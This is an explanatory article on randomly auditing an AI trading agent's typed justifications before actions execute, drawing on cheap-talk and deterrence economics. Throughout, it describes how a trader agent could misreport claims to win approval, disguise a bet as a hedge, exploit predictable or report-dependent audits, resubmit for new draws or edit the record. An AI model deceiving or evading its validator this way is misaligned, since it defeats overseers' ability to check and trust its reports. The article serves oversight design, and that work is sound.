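# Random audits of an AI agent's proposed actions before they are carried out

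## The problem and the basic terms

Random auditing of proposed actions is a way to supervise AI agents, which are programs that take actions such as placing orders or changing files with little human involvement. Before acting, the agent submits the action and the reasons for it to a supervisor, a separate person or program that decides whether to allow the action. Some of the reasons are claims that a program can compare with a record, and the supervisor checks these claims for a random share of the proposals. Tax offices and insurers have long done something similar, examining some of the tax returns and insurance claims they receive and accepting the rest unchecked.

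*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) gave the fullest description of such a scheme for AI agents. In its example, one agent on a trading desk, the trader, proposes positions, and another, the risk manager, approves or rejects them. Suppose the desk may carry at most 100 units of risk. The trader proposes to sell stock-index futures, contracts that make money for the seller when share prices fall, and reports that the sale would leave the desk at 96. If the desk already owns shares in the same companies, the sale is a hedge, because gains on the futures would offset losses on the shares, and 96 is correct. If the desk owns no such shares, the sale is a bet on falling prices, the true figure is 115, and the trade breaks the limit. The order looks the same in both cases. The risk manager could tell which it is by checking the desk's holdings, but that takes time and computation.

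### Why an explanation alone is not enough

Economists call this situation, in which one side of a transaction knows something relevant that the other does not, asymmetric information. When the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) awarded its economics prize for work on the subject, it gave the examples of borrowers who know more than lenders about their chances of repaying and insurance clients who know more than the insurer about their accident risk.

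The trader could explain that the sale is a hedge. Economists call this kind of explanation cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined as communication that is costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Whether cheap talk carries information depends on what the speaker stands to gain. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, illustrated this with Sally, who applies to an employer with a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill. If Sally would be unhappy in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

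A trader that earns its reward from approved trades is in Sally's second position. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives the general argument. If one wording won approval more often than another, every trader would use it, including the speculators, so the wording would no longer separate them from the hedgers. *Cheap Talk* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT lecture notes, therefore lists the sender who always wants a yes among the cases where no equilibrium is informative. An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

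*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that when two sides' interests partly overlap, the speaker reveals only a range in which the truth lies, and that communication improves as their preferences become more alike. In the standard version of the model, suppose the right size for a position is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the trader always prefers a position 0.1 larger than the one the risk manager would choose. The trader can then credibly convey only whether the right size is below or above 0.3, because more precise reports would give the trader a reason to exaggerate.

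The theory is probably too pessimistic about people, who seem to lie less than it predicts, as Farrell and Rabin remark. The same may hold for a language model trained to be truthful. But an explanation can also be wrong when nobody had a motive to mislead. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) documents a case in which a language model's written account of a credit-risk prediction failed checks against the figures supplied to the model in the same run. One case doesn't establish a failure rate, but it shows that a model given the right figures can still describe them incorrectly.

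Communication works differently when the speaker can prove what it says. Sobel uses the example of a pianist who can show her skill by playing. If senders can withhold information but cannot lie, and all of them want to look as good as possible, then the best ones prove their quality, the next best do so to avoid being mistaken for the rest, and so on. Receivers therefore treat silence as a bad sign. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes cheap talk and fully verifiable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum. Random audits fall in between, since the trader can make a false claim but takes a risk by doing so.

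### Four ways to decide

The risk manager has four broad options: approve everything, reject whatever is unclear, check everything, or check a random share. Suppose it receives 1,000 unclear proposals a day, each with four claims attached, and 100 of these proposals would break the limit. Assume for simplicity that checks never err and that, under random checking, the risk manager approves every proposal it does not check. The average results would be as follows.

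| What the risk manager does | Bad trades executed | Good trades refused | Claims checked | Trades delayed by a check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Approves everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects whatever is unclear | 0 | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks everything | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Checks a random 30%; the trader carries on as before | 70 | 0 | 1,200 | 300 |
| Checks a random 30%; the trader stops proposing bad trades | 0 | 0 | 1,080 | 270 |

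A cautious validator with no means of checking proposals will tend to reject whatever is unclear, which looks safe but loses the 900 sound trades. Bańka and Chudziak call this loss the "cost of silence", because the rejected trades comply with the rules but are proposed without anything the risk manager could verify.

Checking everything avoids both kinds of mistake but costs the most. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, notes that putting a police officer in every car would prevent bad driving but would be absurdly expensive. Bańka and Chudziak assume that the cost of verification is proportional to the share of proposals audited times the number of claims checked in each.

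Checking a random share of claims makes sense when each check is expensive or slow, for example because the record sits in another firm's system, a person has to read it, or a risk figure takes an hour to recompute. Delay matters because a hedge placed an hour late may no longer protect against anything. If a program can compare a claim with a record at almost no cost, there is little reason to leave any claim unchecked. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* recommends running its own three checks, which are cheap and automatic, on every claim.

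### Blocking and deterring

The last two rows of the table differ only in the trader's response, and that difference is why random audits are appealing. An audit blocks when it catches a bad trade and the risk manager stops it. Blocking works on any proposer, even one that doesn't know about the audits, but it stops only the bad trades that are audited. If 30 percent of trades are audited, seven bad trades in ten get through. An audit deters when the trader doesn't propose a bad trade because it might be checked. Deterrence can prevent bad proposals whether or not they would have been audited, but only if the proposer responds to the chance of being caught and has something to lose.

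Shavell makes the same distinction in law between preventing an act and threatening a sanction for it. In his account, sanctions work poorly when they are unlikely to be applied or when the offender has little to lose. In those cases, a fence around a reservoir is better than a fine for polluting it. This applies strongly to AI agents, which own nothing that a fine could take. A penalty for an agent has to take some other form, such as a lower score during training or a loss stated in its instructions. Theory can address how large the penalty and the chance of detection must be, but experiments are needed to find out whether agents respond to the penalty.

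A check before execution can block an action as well as deter it, whereas an audit afterwards can only deter or help repair the damage. INTOSAI, the international association of national audit offices, compared the two in its Lima Declaration of 1977, reprinted in *Declarations of Lima and Mexico* (2013). According to the declaration, audit before the fact can prevent damage but creates an excessive amount of work and blurs responsibilities, while audit after the fact makes clear who is accountable and may lead to compensation. INTOSAI called audit after the fact indispensable and left the use of audit before the fact to each country's circumstances. Software for AI agents now uses the same distinction. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) separates scripts that verify preconditions before an agent acts from scripts that verify outcomes once it has finished, and adds a third group that runs during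 the action.

Acting before harm occurs also allows smaller penalties. In an example of Shavell's, an act brings the offender a benefit of 50 and has a one-in-ten chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty that applies only when the harm occurs must be at least 500 to offset the benefit, whereas a penalty that applies every time someone commits the act need only be 50. The same reasoning supports penalising the trader when it makes a false claim, instead of waiting for the trade to lose money.

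### The terms, on the trading case

The trader is the *proposer*, the agent that submits its intended action for approval. The risk manager is the *validator*, the separate person, program or model that approves or rejects the action before anyone carries it out. The trader sends the order with a *justification*, which consists of typed claims and a short text. A *typed claim* is a statement in a fixed field, such as a number or a yes/no value, that a program can compare with a record.

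Bańka and Chudziak use four typed claims: the declared intent (hedge or speculate), whether the risk is within the limit, whether the net delta is within bounds, and the trader's confidence. Delta is how much a position's value changes when the price of the underlying asset moves by one unit. Some of these claims are easier to check than others. A program can recompute a risk figure, but it can judge intent only indirectly, by looking for a holding that the trade would offset. It is hard to say what record would contradict a stated confidence.

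A *misreport* is a justification containing at least one false claim that the agent makes to win approval. For example, the agent would be misreporting if it called the sale a hedge when the desk owns no shares. An honest mistake is not a misreport, although the resulting trade may do as much harm.

An *audit* is a check of some or all of the typed claims against the facts. The *audit probability*, written q, is the chance that the validator audits a given proposal at all. The *audit budget*, B, is the number of typed claims it checks in one audit. The *detection probability*, p, is the overall chance that the validator catches a false justification, and it depends on q, on B and on the accuracy of the check. If one claim in four is false and the validator picks the claims to check at random, then

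p = q × (B/4) × a,

where a is the chance that the check recognises a false claim as false. With q = 0.3, B = 1 and a perfect check, p is only 0.075. Checking all four claims raises it to 0.3. A speculation dressed up as a hedge would probably require false entries for both intent and risk, and a single random draw would then hit a false claim half the time, for a p of 0.15.

The *gating rule* is the fixed rule for approving or rejecting a proposal, based on the proposal itself and any audit result. It also applies to proposals that the validator does not audit. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), a design for governing agents inside companies, uses a simple rule with three outcomes: allow, review or deny. Any matching prohibition overrides a matching permission, and an action goes to review if no rule covers it or if it lacks the required evidence.

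A *safe-margin exception* is a gating rule that approves a proposal without full claims when its reported figures are well inside the limits. For example, it could approve a trade that would bring the desk to 40 out of an allowed 100. The exception saves effort on easy cases, but it is only as safe as the source of the reported figures.

The *bad approval rate* is the share of approved actions that break the rules. If the risk manager approves 200 trades and two exceed the limit, the rate is 1 percent. A validator can reach a rate of zero by approving almost nothing, so the rate means little without the number of good trades refused.

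In a *report-independent audit*, the choice of what to check does not depend on what the proposer reported. A risk manager that picks claims to check at random runs this kind of audit. If it instead always checks the intent field when a trader declares a hedge, its choice depends on the report, and a trader that knows this can lie in a different field. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies this problem for language models that report which factors influenced an answer. It examines when truthful reporting is still the best strategy if the report can affect what the verifier checks.

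*Commitment*, finally, means that the validator is bound in advance to an audit probability, even when checking no longer seems worth the money. If the threat of audits has made every trader honest, for example, the risk manager is tempted to stop auditing. *Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment*, a model of insurance fraud, finds that when an insurer cannot credibly commit to auditing, the customer's best strategy is to lie some of the time.

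### Old parts, new combination

Most of these ideas are decades old. Sobel traces the models of verifiable disclosure to 1981 work by Grossman and Milgrom, a year before Sobel and Crawford's paper on cheap talk. In *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, Carroll and Egorov (2019) showed that a receiver who can verify only one dimension of a multidimensional report can in many cases still learn all of it by choosing that dimension at random. In computing, *TAO* (2025) combined deposits, forfeits and randomized audits to police neural-network computations that one party runs for another. Its audits test whether the computation was correct, and they don't require an agent to give reasons for an action.

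In April 2026, Bańka and Chudziak published a mechanism that combines all four parts of the approach: an AI agent justifies a proposed action with typed claims, a validator audits a random share of them before the action is carried out, a detected falsehood carries a penalty, and a fixed rule rejects unclear proposals that contain nothing to check. They present the mechanism for others to implement and do not claim a new equilibrium theorem.

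## How the exchange–audit protocol works, step by step

In Bańka and Chudziak's protocol, every proposed trade goes through the same three stages: submission, a possible audit and the gating rule.

### What the trader submits

The justification is a pair, r = (c, t), where c is the set of typed claims and t is the short text. Audits cover only c. The text may help a person follow the trade, but it remains cheap talk because the protocol has no way to test it. In their main experiment, Bańka and Chudziak limited the text to 60 words and charged the trader for each word. The trader used 17 or 18 words on average.

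The four claims in c cover intent, risk, net delta and confidence. Net delta is the sum of the deltas of everything the desk holds that depends on the same asset, so gains and losses offset each other. *2360. Options*, a rule from FINRA, the body that oversees brokers in the United States, expresses it as the number of shares a firm would have to own or sell short to cancel the effect of small price changes on its options.

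Suppose the desk owns ten option contracts, each on 100 shares, and each contract gains $60 when the share price rises by $1. Together they gain $600, as much as 600 shares would, so the desk's net delta is 600. If the desk also sells short 500 shares of the same stock, it loses $500 on them when the price rises by $1, and its net delta falls to 100. If its bound is 200, the desk can then truthfully report that its net delta is within bounds. A hedge usually moves net delta towards zero, while a bet on the direction of prices moves it away.

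The net-delta figure depends on the pricing model used to estimate how much an option would gain. FINRA exempts fully hedged options positions from its position limits, but only if the firm calculates the hedge with a permitted model. The Options Clearing Corporation has one such model, and some firms may use their own. Two models can give different deltas for the same option, so the trader and the risk manager have to agree on a model before the net-delta claim is clearly true or false.

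The format also limits what a trader can say. Each field holds a number or a category, so the trader cannot say that a trade is a hedge if tomorrow's share purchase goes through. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that more complex negotiations would need claims that can express conditions and probabilities.

### What an audit does

An audit starts with probability q. If it does, the risk manager draws B different claims at random from the four and compares each with the record. The audit passes if every checked claim holds, fails if at least one does not, and is inconclusive if there was nothing to check.

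An honest mistake produces the same mismatch as a deliberate misreport, so a failed audit does not prove that the trader lied. A passed audit confirms only the claims that the risk manager drew.

The chance that an audit finds a problem depends on how many claims it checks and how many are false. If the audit detects every false claim it checks, the chances are as follows.

| False claims among the four | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 3 | B = 4 |
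|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Two | 50% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Three | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Multiplying these figures by q gives the detection probability p. The figures are somewhat optimistic because the four fields are not equally easy to check. With B = 1, a quarter of all audits check the confidence field, for which there may be no record to compare. Bańka and Chudziak mention that an institution could give priority to a core claim such as intent, but with a budget of one, that would leave the other three claims unchecked.

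### The gating rule

The rule can be set out as a decision tree with two main branches.

- No audit takes place (probability 1 − q).
  - All four claims are present and describe a compliant trade: approve.
  - Claims are missing, but the reported figures are well inside the limits: approve under the safe-margin exception.
  - Claims are missing and the figures are close to the limits: reject.
- An audit takes place (probability q).
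  - Claims are missing: the audit is inconclusive, so reject.
  - The audit budget is zero: the audit is inconclusive, and a cautious validator rejects.
  - At least one checked claim is false: the audit fails, so reject and apply the penalty.
  - Every checked claim holds: the audit passes, so approve.

When q is low, most approvals come from the first line of the tree, where the risk manager accepts the claims without checking them.

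The safe-margin exception seems to apply only when there is no audit. In the simulation, the risk manager approved about 9 percent of proposals submitted without claims when it never audited, and none when it always audited. An audit therefore hurts a trader who submits a safe trade without claims, because the audit finds nothing to confirm. A desk could avoid this by testing the margin before randomly deciding whether to audit, but then a trader could avoid every audit by reporting low enough figures.

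A program has to handle the unusual case of an audit with B = 0, which checks no claims and so finds no failures. A carelessly written program might count that as a pass. If the program rejects the proposal instead, then at q = 0.3 it rejects three proposals in ten at random, honest or not. It could also apply the rule for unaudited proposals, in which case the audit adds overhead without affecting the decision. Bańka and Chudziak report results for budgets of one, two and four claims, so their findings don't depend on how the program handles B = 0.

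If the program sampled only the fields the trader had filled in, a speculator could leave the intent field blank and pass the audit with the other three. A missing claim therefore has to count against the proposal, even if all the other claims are true.

### Three proposals

Take the desk with a risk limit of 100 and suppose that its rules allow only hedges once its risk is above 90. The risk manager audits with q = 0.3 and B = 1, and its checks never err. The trader submits three proposals:

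- a real hedge that would leave the desk at 96, with four true claims
- the same hedge with no claims
- a bet on falling prices that would leave the desk at 97, which the trader calls a hedge; the other three claims are true.

| Proposal | No audit (70%) | Audit of one claim (30%) | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Hedge with true claims | Approve | Pass, approve | 100% |
| Hedge without claims | Reject | Inconclusive, reject | 0% |
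| Bet declared as a hedge | Approve | Reject if the draw falls on intent, otherwise approve | 92.5% |

The honest trader with a full set of claims always gets its trade, though 30 percent of the time it has to wait for a check. The silent trader never gets its trade, even though the trade is equally sound. If that trade had left the desk at 40, the safe-margin exception would have let it through 70 percent of the time.

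In 70 percent of cases there is no audit, and in another 22.5 percent the audit checks one of the true claims, so the dishonest trader gets through 92.5 percent of the time. Checking all four claims in each audit would lower this to 70 percent. At these settings the protocol blocks few bad trades, so it has to rely mainly on the penalty to deter them.

### What each side pays

Justifying a trade adds expense and delay, even when everything the trader says is true. A language model has to generate the claims and the text, and the expense rises with the number of tokens (the pieces of words that such models read and write). The opportunity may also be gone by the time the order is ready.

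The risk manager's expected cost per proposal is k × q × B, where k is the cost of checking one claim. The risk manager could audit 40 percent of proposals and check one claim each time, or audit 10 percent and check all four. Both plans check an average of 0.4 claims per proposal, so they have the same expected cost. If the trader has made one false claim, either plan has a 10 percent chance of detecting it. If the trader has made two, the chance of detecting at least one rises to 20 percent under the first plan but stays at 10 percent under the second, because an audit that checks all four claims would already catch a single false one.

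This suggests that a risk manager should check a little in many proposals rather than a lot in a few, but the formula leaves out the fixed cost of starting each audit. Out of 1,000 proposals, the first plan would hold up 400 and the second only 100. If each audit means requesting access to another firm's system, for example, checking all four claims at once may well be cheaper.

In the simulation, the trader earns a reward for an approved trade, loses part of its payoff for each word of text, and receives a penalty when an audit fails. Bańka and Chudziak measure welfare as the sum of the two agents' payoffs, including an overhead deduction for each audit, whether or not the risk manager approves the trade. They do not list delay among the simulation's deductions, though it could be the largest cost on a real trading desk.

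### Why silence has to be costly

The desk loses value when the risk manager rejects borderline trades submitted without claims, but this policy also gives the trader a reason to supply claims. Suppose an approved trade is worth 1 to the trader and providing a justification reduces that by 0.05. If the risk manager approved borderline trades without claims, the trader would get 1 by staying silent and 0.95 by explaining itself, so it would stay silent. If the risk manager rejects such trades, the trader gets nothing by staying silent and 0.95 by giving an honest justification.

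*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) makes a similar argument about a seller of apples in closed boxes that can hold up to 100 each. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may withhold the number, but cannot lie about it. If the label is blank, a buyer should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. Likewise, a box labeled "at least six" must contain exactly six. Since the buyer always assumes the worst that the label allows, the seller does best by stating the true number. This holds even for a monopolist with no reputation to protect.

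Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but cannot misreport them. The model also has an equilibrium in which the buyer ignores everything and the salesman reveals nothing. Milgrom set it aside as unreasonable because a buyer who received precise and reliable information would use it. The protocol rules it out directly because the gating rule requires the risk manager to respond to claims.

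Milgrom's result depends on the buyer being able to tell when the salesman is holding something back. A form with four fixed fields meets this condition for the four things it covers, because a blank field is visible. If the trader could choose which facts to present, it would choose the most favourable ones, as the salesman does in a version of Milgrom's model where the buyer can take in only a limited number of facts. The buyer then assumes that the unreported facts are no better than the worst of those reported.

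The protocol differs from these models in what silence implies. In Grossman's example the buyer is right to be suspicious, because the unlabelled box is empty. Bańka and Chudziak's risk manager rejects silent borderline trades because its rule requires it to, and in their test of silence all of those trades complied with the limits. The approvals lost in that test therefore show the effect of a cautious rule and are not evidence that silent traders have something to hide.

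#### Why the claims must be verifiable

If the apple seller could print any number on the box without consequences, a seller with an empty box would print 100, and buyers could learn nothing from the label. Similarly, if nobody could check a trader's claims, rejecting silent proposals would only lead speculators to fill in the form with made-up claims.

For Grossman, a claim is verifiable if an outsider can test it. A jeweller can guarantee a diamond's weight because an outsider can weigh it, but a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world is too vague to test. The risk claim is like the diamond's weight, provided that both sides agree on how to calculate the risk, while the confidence claim is closer to the doctor's claim.

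Grossman suggested offering a warranty on something easy to observe when a quality is hard to verify. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can tell when it breaks down. A desk could check confidence in a similar way, by seeing whether trades submitted with 90 percent confidence turn out as predicted about nine times in ten. That would take many trades, so it could not help the desk decide whether to approve the first one.

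The trader can lie under random audits, so the results for sellers who cannot lie apply only partly. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models a sender who wants to look better than it is but suffers a loss when it misrepresents the truth. The sender almost always exaggerates, and however large the loss, some senders of different quality make the same top claim. Random audits impose a similar loss, equal on average to the detection probability times the penalty, so Kartik's result suggests that some exaggeration would remain. A yes/no field would also make it hard to see, because a trade that takes the desk to 101 requires the same false answer as one that takes it to 150.

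A trader may also stay silent for innocent reasons. Grossman noted that full disclosure breaks down when disclosure is costly, as it always is under the protocol. If a trade is worth less to the trader than the cost of justifying it, the trader will propose it without claims or not propose it at all. The trader may also not know the answer. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose quality test is sometimes inconclusive. When the test shows low quality, the seller says nothing and is mistaken for one whose test was inconclusive. Similarly, a trading agent without access to the desk's holdings could not honestly say whether a sale was a hedge. Rejecting all silent proposals would penalise that agent, but accepting them would let speculators conceal their motives by saying nothing.

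### What the design assumes

Bańka and Chudziak assume that every audit can consult an unambiguous record of the truth. They acknowledge that in practice the truth may be unclear, arrive late or be an estimate itself, and they leave audit errors to future work. If each check wrongly rejects a true claim 5 percent of the time, and these errors are independent, an honest trader will fail 5 percent of one-claim audits but about 19 percent of four-claim audits. The trader must also have no control over the record, because a trader that can edit the list of holdings can make a false intent claim pass.

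The sampling must be unpredictable, or the trader could lie only in the claims the risk manager won't check. The draw should therefore happen after the trader submits its claims. Bańka and Chudziak published the random seeds from their experiments, the numbers a program starts from when generating random draws, so that others could reproduce the results. A real trading desk would have to keep its seeds secret. It would also need a rule on resubmission, because a trader that could resubmit a rejected order would get a new draw each time. The protocol doesn't cover resubmission because it treats each proposal as a single encounter.

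Finally, the validator has to follow its own rule. A human risk manager under pressure to approve more trades might start accepting borderline proposals without claims, and traders would soon have no reason to supply them. Bańka and Chudziak recommend leaving the consistency checks to a simple rule-based program that ignores the free text. A language model might be persuaded by the text, which would bring back the problem the typed claims were meant to solve.

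## Theory: when a random audit makes a false justification unprofitable

When audits are rare and brief, the exchange–audit protocol relies mainly on the penalty to deter bad trades. The required penalty depends on how much the trader could gain from a bad trade and how likely an audit is to catch it.

### The break-even condition

Bańka and Chudziak write V for the trader's gain when the risk manager approves a trade that breaks the rules, and L for its loss when an audit exposes the false justification. A trader that misreports gains V with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p, so on average it earns

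(1 − p)V − pL.

If the trader told the truth about the same trade, the risk manager would reject it and the trader would earn nothing. When a true and a false justification cost the same to write, misreporting therefore doesn't pay if

p ≥ V/(V + L).

If V is 1 and L is 2, audits must catch at least one misreport in three. If V is 2 and L is 1, they must catch two in three, and if V is 1 and L is 4, one in five is enough. Only the ratio of L to V matters, so the trader can count both in dollars or both in points of training reward.

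When the costs differ, any extra cost of writing the false justification is subtracted from the gain. With V = 1 and L = 2, an extra cost of 0.05 lowers the threshold from 33.3 to 31.7 percent. Bańka and Chudziak's published inequality reverses the two costs, which would raise the threshold to 35 percent. This doesn't follow from their payoff formulas and is probably a sign error. The discrepancy has no effect when the costs are equal.

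A fixed penalty also deters misreports with small gains better than those with large ones. With L at 2, catching one misreport in three is enough to deter a bad trade worth 1 to the trader, but deterring one worth 3 would require catching three in five. A desk that doesn't know how much each bad trade is worth to the trader could set L for the largest plausible gain, or make the penalty grow with the size of the trade.

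The condition assumes that the trader cares only about its average payoff, so that a one-in-ten chance of losing 10 is as bad as losing 1 for certain. It also assumes that the trader knows the audit probability p. A trader that underestimates p may misreport even when doing so is unprofitable, and one that overestimates p may report honestly even when misreporting would be profitable. The condition does not address whether the validator will keep auditing at the announced rate.

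### Becker, Townsend, and Mookherjee and Png

The theory builds on a 1968 paper on crime by the economist Gary Becker. As *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains, Becker assumed that an offender weighs the gain from breaking a rule against the probability and severity of punishment. An enforcer can therefore make up for rare inspections with heavier penalties. If the gain is 1, a penalty of 4 makes breaking the rule unprofitable when the chance of detection is at least 20 percent, while a penalty of 99 does so at only 1 percent.

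This substitution soon reaches a limit with people. A fine cannot take more than the offender owns, and workers will turn down a job that exposes them to ruinous penalties unless the pay makes up for the risk. Gans and Holden (2026) argue in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* that these limits largely disappear for an AI agent, because the company that trains it also decides how heavily the training objective penalises misconduct.

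Robert Townsend's 1979 model added the cost of finding out the truth. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) describes this model as a problem in which a planner can pay for an audit before deciding who gets what. Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png studied random audits in the same framework in 1989. The break-even condition shows why random audits can save money. If a one-in-three chance of an audit already makes lying unprofitable, auditing every report would triple the cost without making anyone more honest.

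### Auditing before or after the trade

The condition above applies to an audit before execution, where a trader that fails loses the trade as well as paying the penalty. If the audit comes after the trade, the trader has already collected V and keeps it. Its average earnings from misreporting are then V − pL, so the penalty must satisfy

L ≥ V/p.

For an audit before execution, the same rearrangement gives

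L ≥ V/p − V.

The penalty can therefore be smaller by exactly V. For a gain of 1, the figures are as follows.

| Detection probability | Penalty needed after the trade | Penalty needed before the trade |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 7.5% | 13.3 | 12.3 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 0.1 |

When an audit is likely to detect a false justification, losing the trade is most of the punishment. When detection is unlikely, auditing before the trade reduces the penalty needed for deterrence by only a small fraction, and its main advantage is that it blocks some of the bad trades.

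An audit after the trade may be more accurate, because by then the desk can see what the trader did with the position. It would have to catch about 43 percent of misreports to deter as well as an early audit that catches 30 percent. Timing also matters less if the desk can reverse the trade and take back the profit, since the trader then loses V in either case. According to Dai and colleagues, early and late audits in general differ mainly in how severely the planner can punish, because a planner that audits early can withhold the resource altogether.

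### When an audit checks only some of the claims

A small audit budget reduces p and so raises the penalty needed. If k of the four claims are false, an audit of B claims finds at least one of them with probability

1 − C(4 − k, B)/C(4, B),

where C(n, B) is the number of ways to choose B items from n. The fraction is the share of possible draws that contain only true claims. As before, multiplying by q gives p.

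With q = 0.3, B = 1 and one false claim, p is 0.075, and L must be about 12 times V. If the trader has to make two false claims, L need only be 5.7 times V. If each audit covers all four claims, L need only be 2.3 times V, however many are false.

For a trader that needs only one false claim, the share of proposals that the risk manager must audit is as follows.

| Gain and loss | Detection needed | B = 1 | B = 2 | B = 3 | B = 4 |
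|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| V = 1, L = 4 | 20% | 80% | 40% | 27% | 20% |
| V = 1, L = 2 | 33% | not possible | 67% | 44% | 33% |
| V = 2, L = 1 | 67% | not possible | not possible | 89% | 67% |

With a budget of one, p cannot exceed 25 percent, so audits can deter the trader only if L is at least three times V.

The design of the form also matters, because a trader will make as few false claims as it can. Suppose the desk adds two fields, one naming the holding that a hedge offsets and one giving its size. A bet disguised as a hedge now needs three false entries out of six instead of one out of four, so a single random check finds one of them half the time. At q = 0.3, the penalty needed falls from about 12 to 5.7 times V. If the desk instead added four fields that a speculator could fill in truthfully, a single check would find the false entry only one time in eight, and the penalty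 would have to be almost 26 times V.

### When the checks make mistakes

If audits never failed an honest trader, a desk could set L as high as it liked. Bańka and Chudziak's payoffs can be extended to cover audit errors in one step, though their paper does not include this extension.

Let s be the chance that an audit fails a proposal with a false claim, and f the chance that it fails a proposal whose claims are all true. A trader that misreports is caught with probability qs, so deterrence requires qs ≥ V/(V + L). An honest trader faces the same penalty with probability qf. If its trade is also worth V, it earns (1 − qf)V − qfL on average, and it will keep proposing only if this is not negative. Both conditions hold when

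qf ≤ V/(V + L) ≤ qs.

If q = 0.5, s = 0.8, f = 0.05 and V = 1, audits catch 40 percent of misreports and wrongly fail 2.5 percent of honest proposals. The penalty must be at least 1.5 to deter misreports and at most 39 to keep honest traders in business. A penalty that does both exists whenever an audit fails false proposals more often than true ones.

The range of workable penalties is narrower if honest trades are worth less than dishonest ones. If a bad trade is worth 1 and an honest hedge only 0.2, the upper limit falls from 39 to 7.8. Even a penalty inside the range can deter some honest trades. With a penalty L of 10, an honest trader should give up any trade worth less than about 0.26, because the risk of a false alarm outweighs the profit.

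Checking more claims lowers both limits on the penalty. Suppose each check catches a false claim 80 percent of the time and wrongly fails a true one 5 percent of the time, q is still 0.5, and a misreport contains one false claim. With B = 1, the check usually falls on a true claim, and the penalty must be between about 7.4 and 39. With B = 4, it must be between about 1.4 and 9.8. A desk that can impose only mild penalties should therefore check every claim in an audit, while a desk with severe fixed penalties should check few, or honest traders will leave.

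False alarms also make up a growing share of failed audits as deterrence improves. If 100 of 1,000 proposals are bad, the audits in the first example catch about 40 of them and wrongly fail about 22 honest ones. If deterrence cuts the number of bad proposals to 10, the audits catch 4 and wrongly fail about 25 honest ones. Most failed audits are then mistakes that someone has to sort out. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) studies a regulator in a similar position, and finds that the false alarm rate matters as much as the intensity of detection when too few people are available to review the violations an AI system flags.

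### What an AI agent can lose

L is a number in the formulas, but for a real agent it has to be something that changes the agent's behaviour. It could be a lower reward in training, the loss of money that the agent's owner has deposited, or a worse position in later dealings.

#### Training reward

Agarwal and colleagues apply Becker's calculation to a model, the solver, that answers questions while a second model, the auditor, decides which answers to send for closer examination. The solver receives a reward of r_A unless an audit finds misbehaviour, in which case it receives r_M, a smaller or negative amount. Misbehaviour also brings an extra benefit, Ω, for example because ordinary training favours a persuasive wrong answer over an admission of uncertainty. The solver does better by behaving well when

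audit probability × (r_A − r_M) > Ω.

With rewards of 1 and −1 and an extra benefit Ω of 0.3, an audit probability above 15 percent makes a false justification unprofitable. This threshold applies to audits done after the action, because the solver then keeps Ω even if it is caught.

Agarwal and colleagues use "incentivized" narrowly to mean that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely, whether or not the solver thinks about rewards. But training can only reinforce or discourage behaviour that occurs during it. People may obey a rule because they have read about the penalty, whereas a training penalty has no direct effect until an audit imposes it. If audits catch one misreport in a thousand and the agent makes 500 misreports during training, there is about a 60 percent chance that it never receives the penalty.

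*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds a fine to training. Normally, a reward model, a program trained to predict people's preferences, scores each answer. An audited answer instead receives a more reliable score, minus a fine if the original score was too high by more than a set tolerance. Suppose the original score is 1.7, the more reliable score is 0.2, the tolerance is 0.5, and the fine is 2 for each point beyond the tolerance. The original score is 1.5 too high, which is 1 point beyond the tolerance. An audit therefore removes the excess of 1.5 (V) and imposes a fine of 2 (L), leaving a score of −1.8. If audits cover at least 43 percent of answers, the inflated answer scores no better on average than an honest answer scoring 0.2.

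Once training is over, the company can no longer penalise the agent directly through reward. The agent may have learned to avoid misreporting in general, or only in situations like those in training. A desk can describe a penalty in the agent's instructions and use failed audits in later training, but neither is guaranteed to affect the agent's choices as a loss would. Gans and Holden warn that a nominal sanction need not change how an agent ranks its options.

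#### A stake posted by the owner

The agent's owner could deposit money and forfeit it if the agent fails an audit. Shi, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *AME*, work out how large such a deposit must be in a market where firms run AI computations for others. A firm is paid R for a task and can save money by doing only part of the work. Its work is checked with probability p, and if it fails the check, it loses its payment and a share γ of its deposit S. A failed check also lowers the firm's reputation score, so it may lose future business.

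Honest work pays when

S/R > (1/γ) × (δη/p − βΔV/R − 1).

Here η is the cost of the work as a share of the payment, δ is the share of that cost that cheating saves, and βΔV is the present value of the business the firm would lose if its reputation were damaged. The final −1 reflects the payment the firm forfeits on this task.

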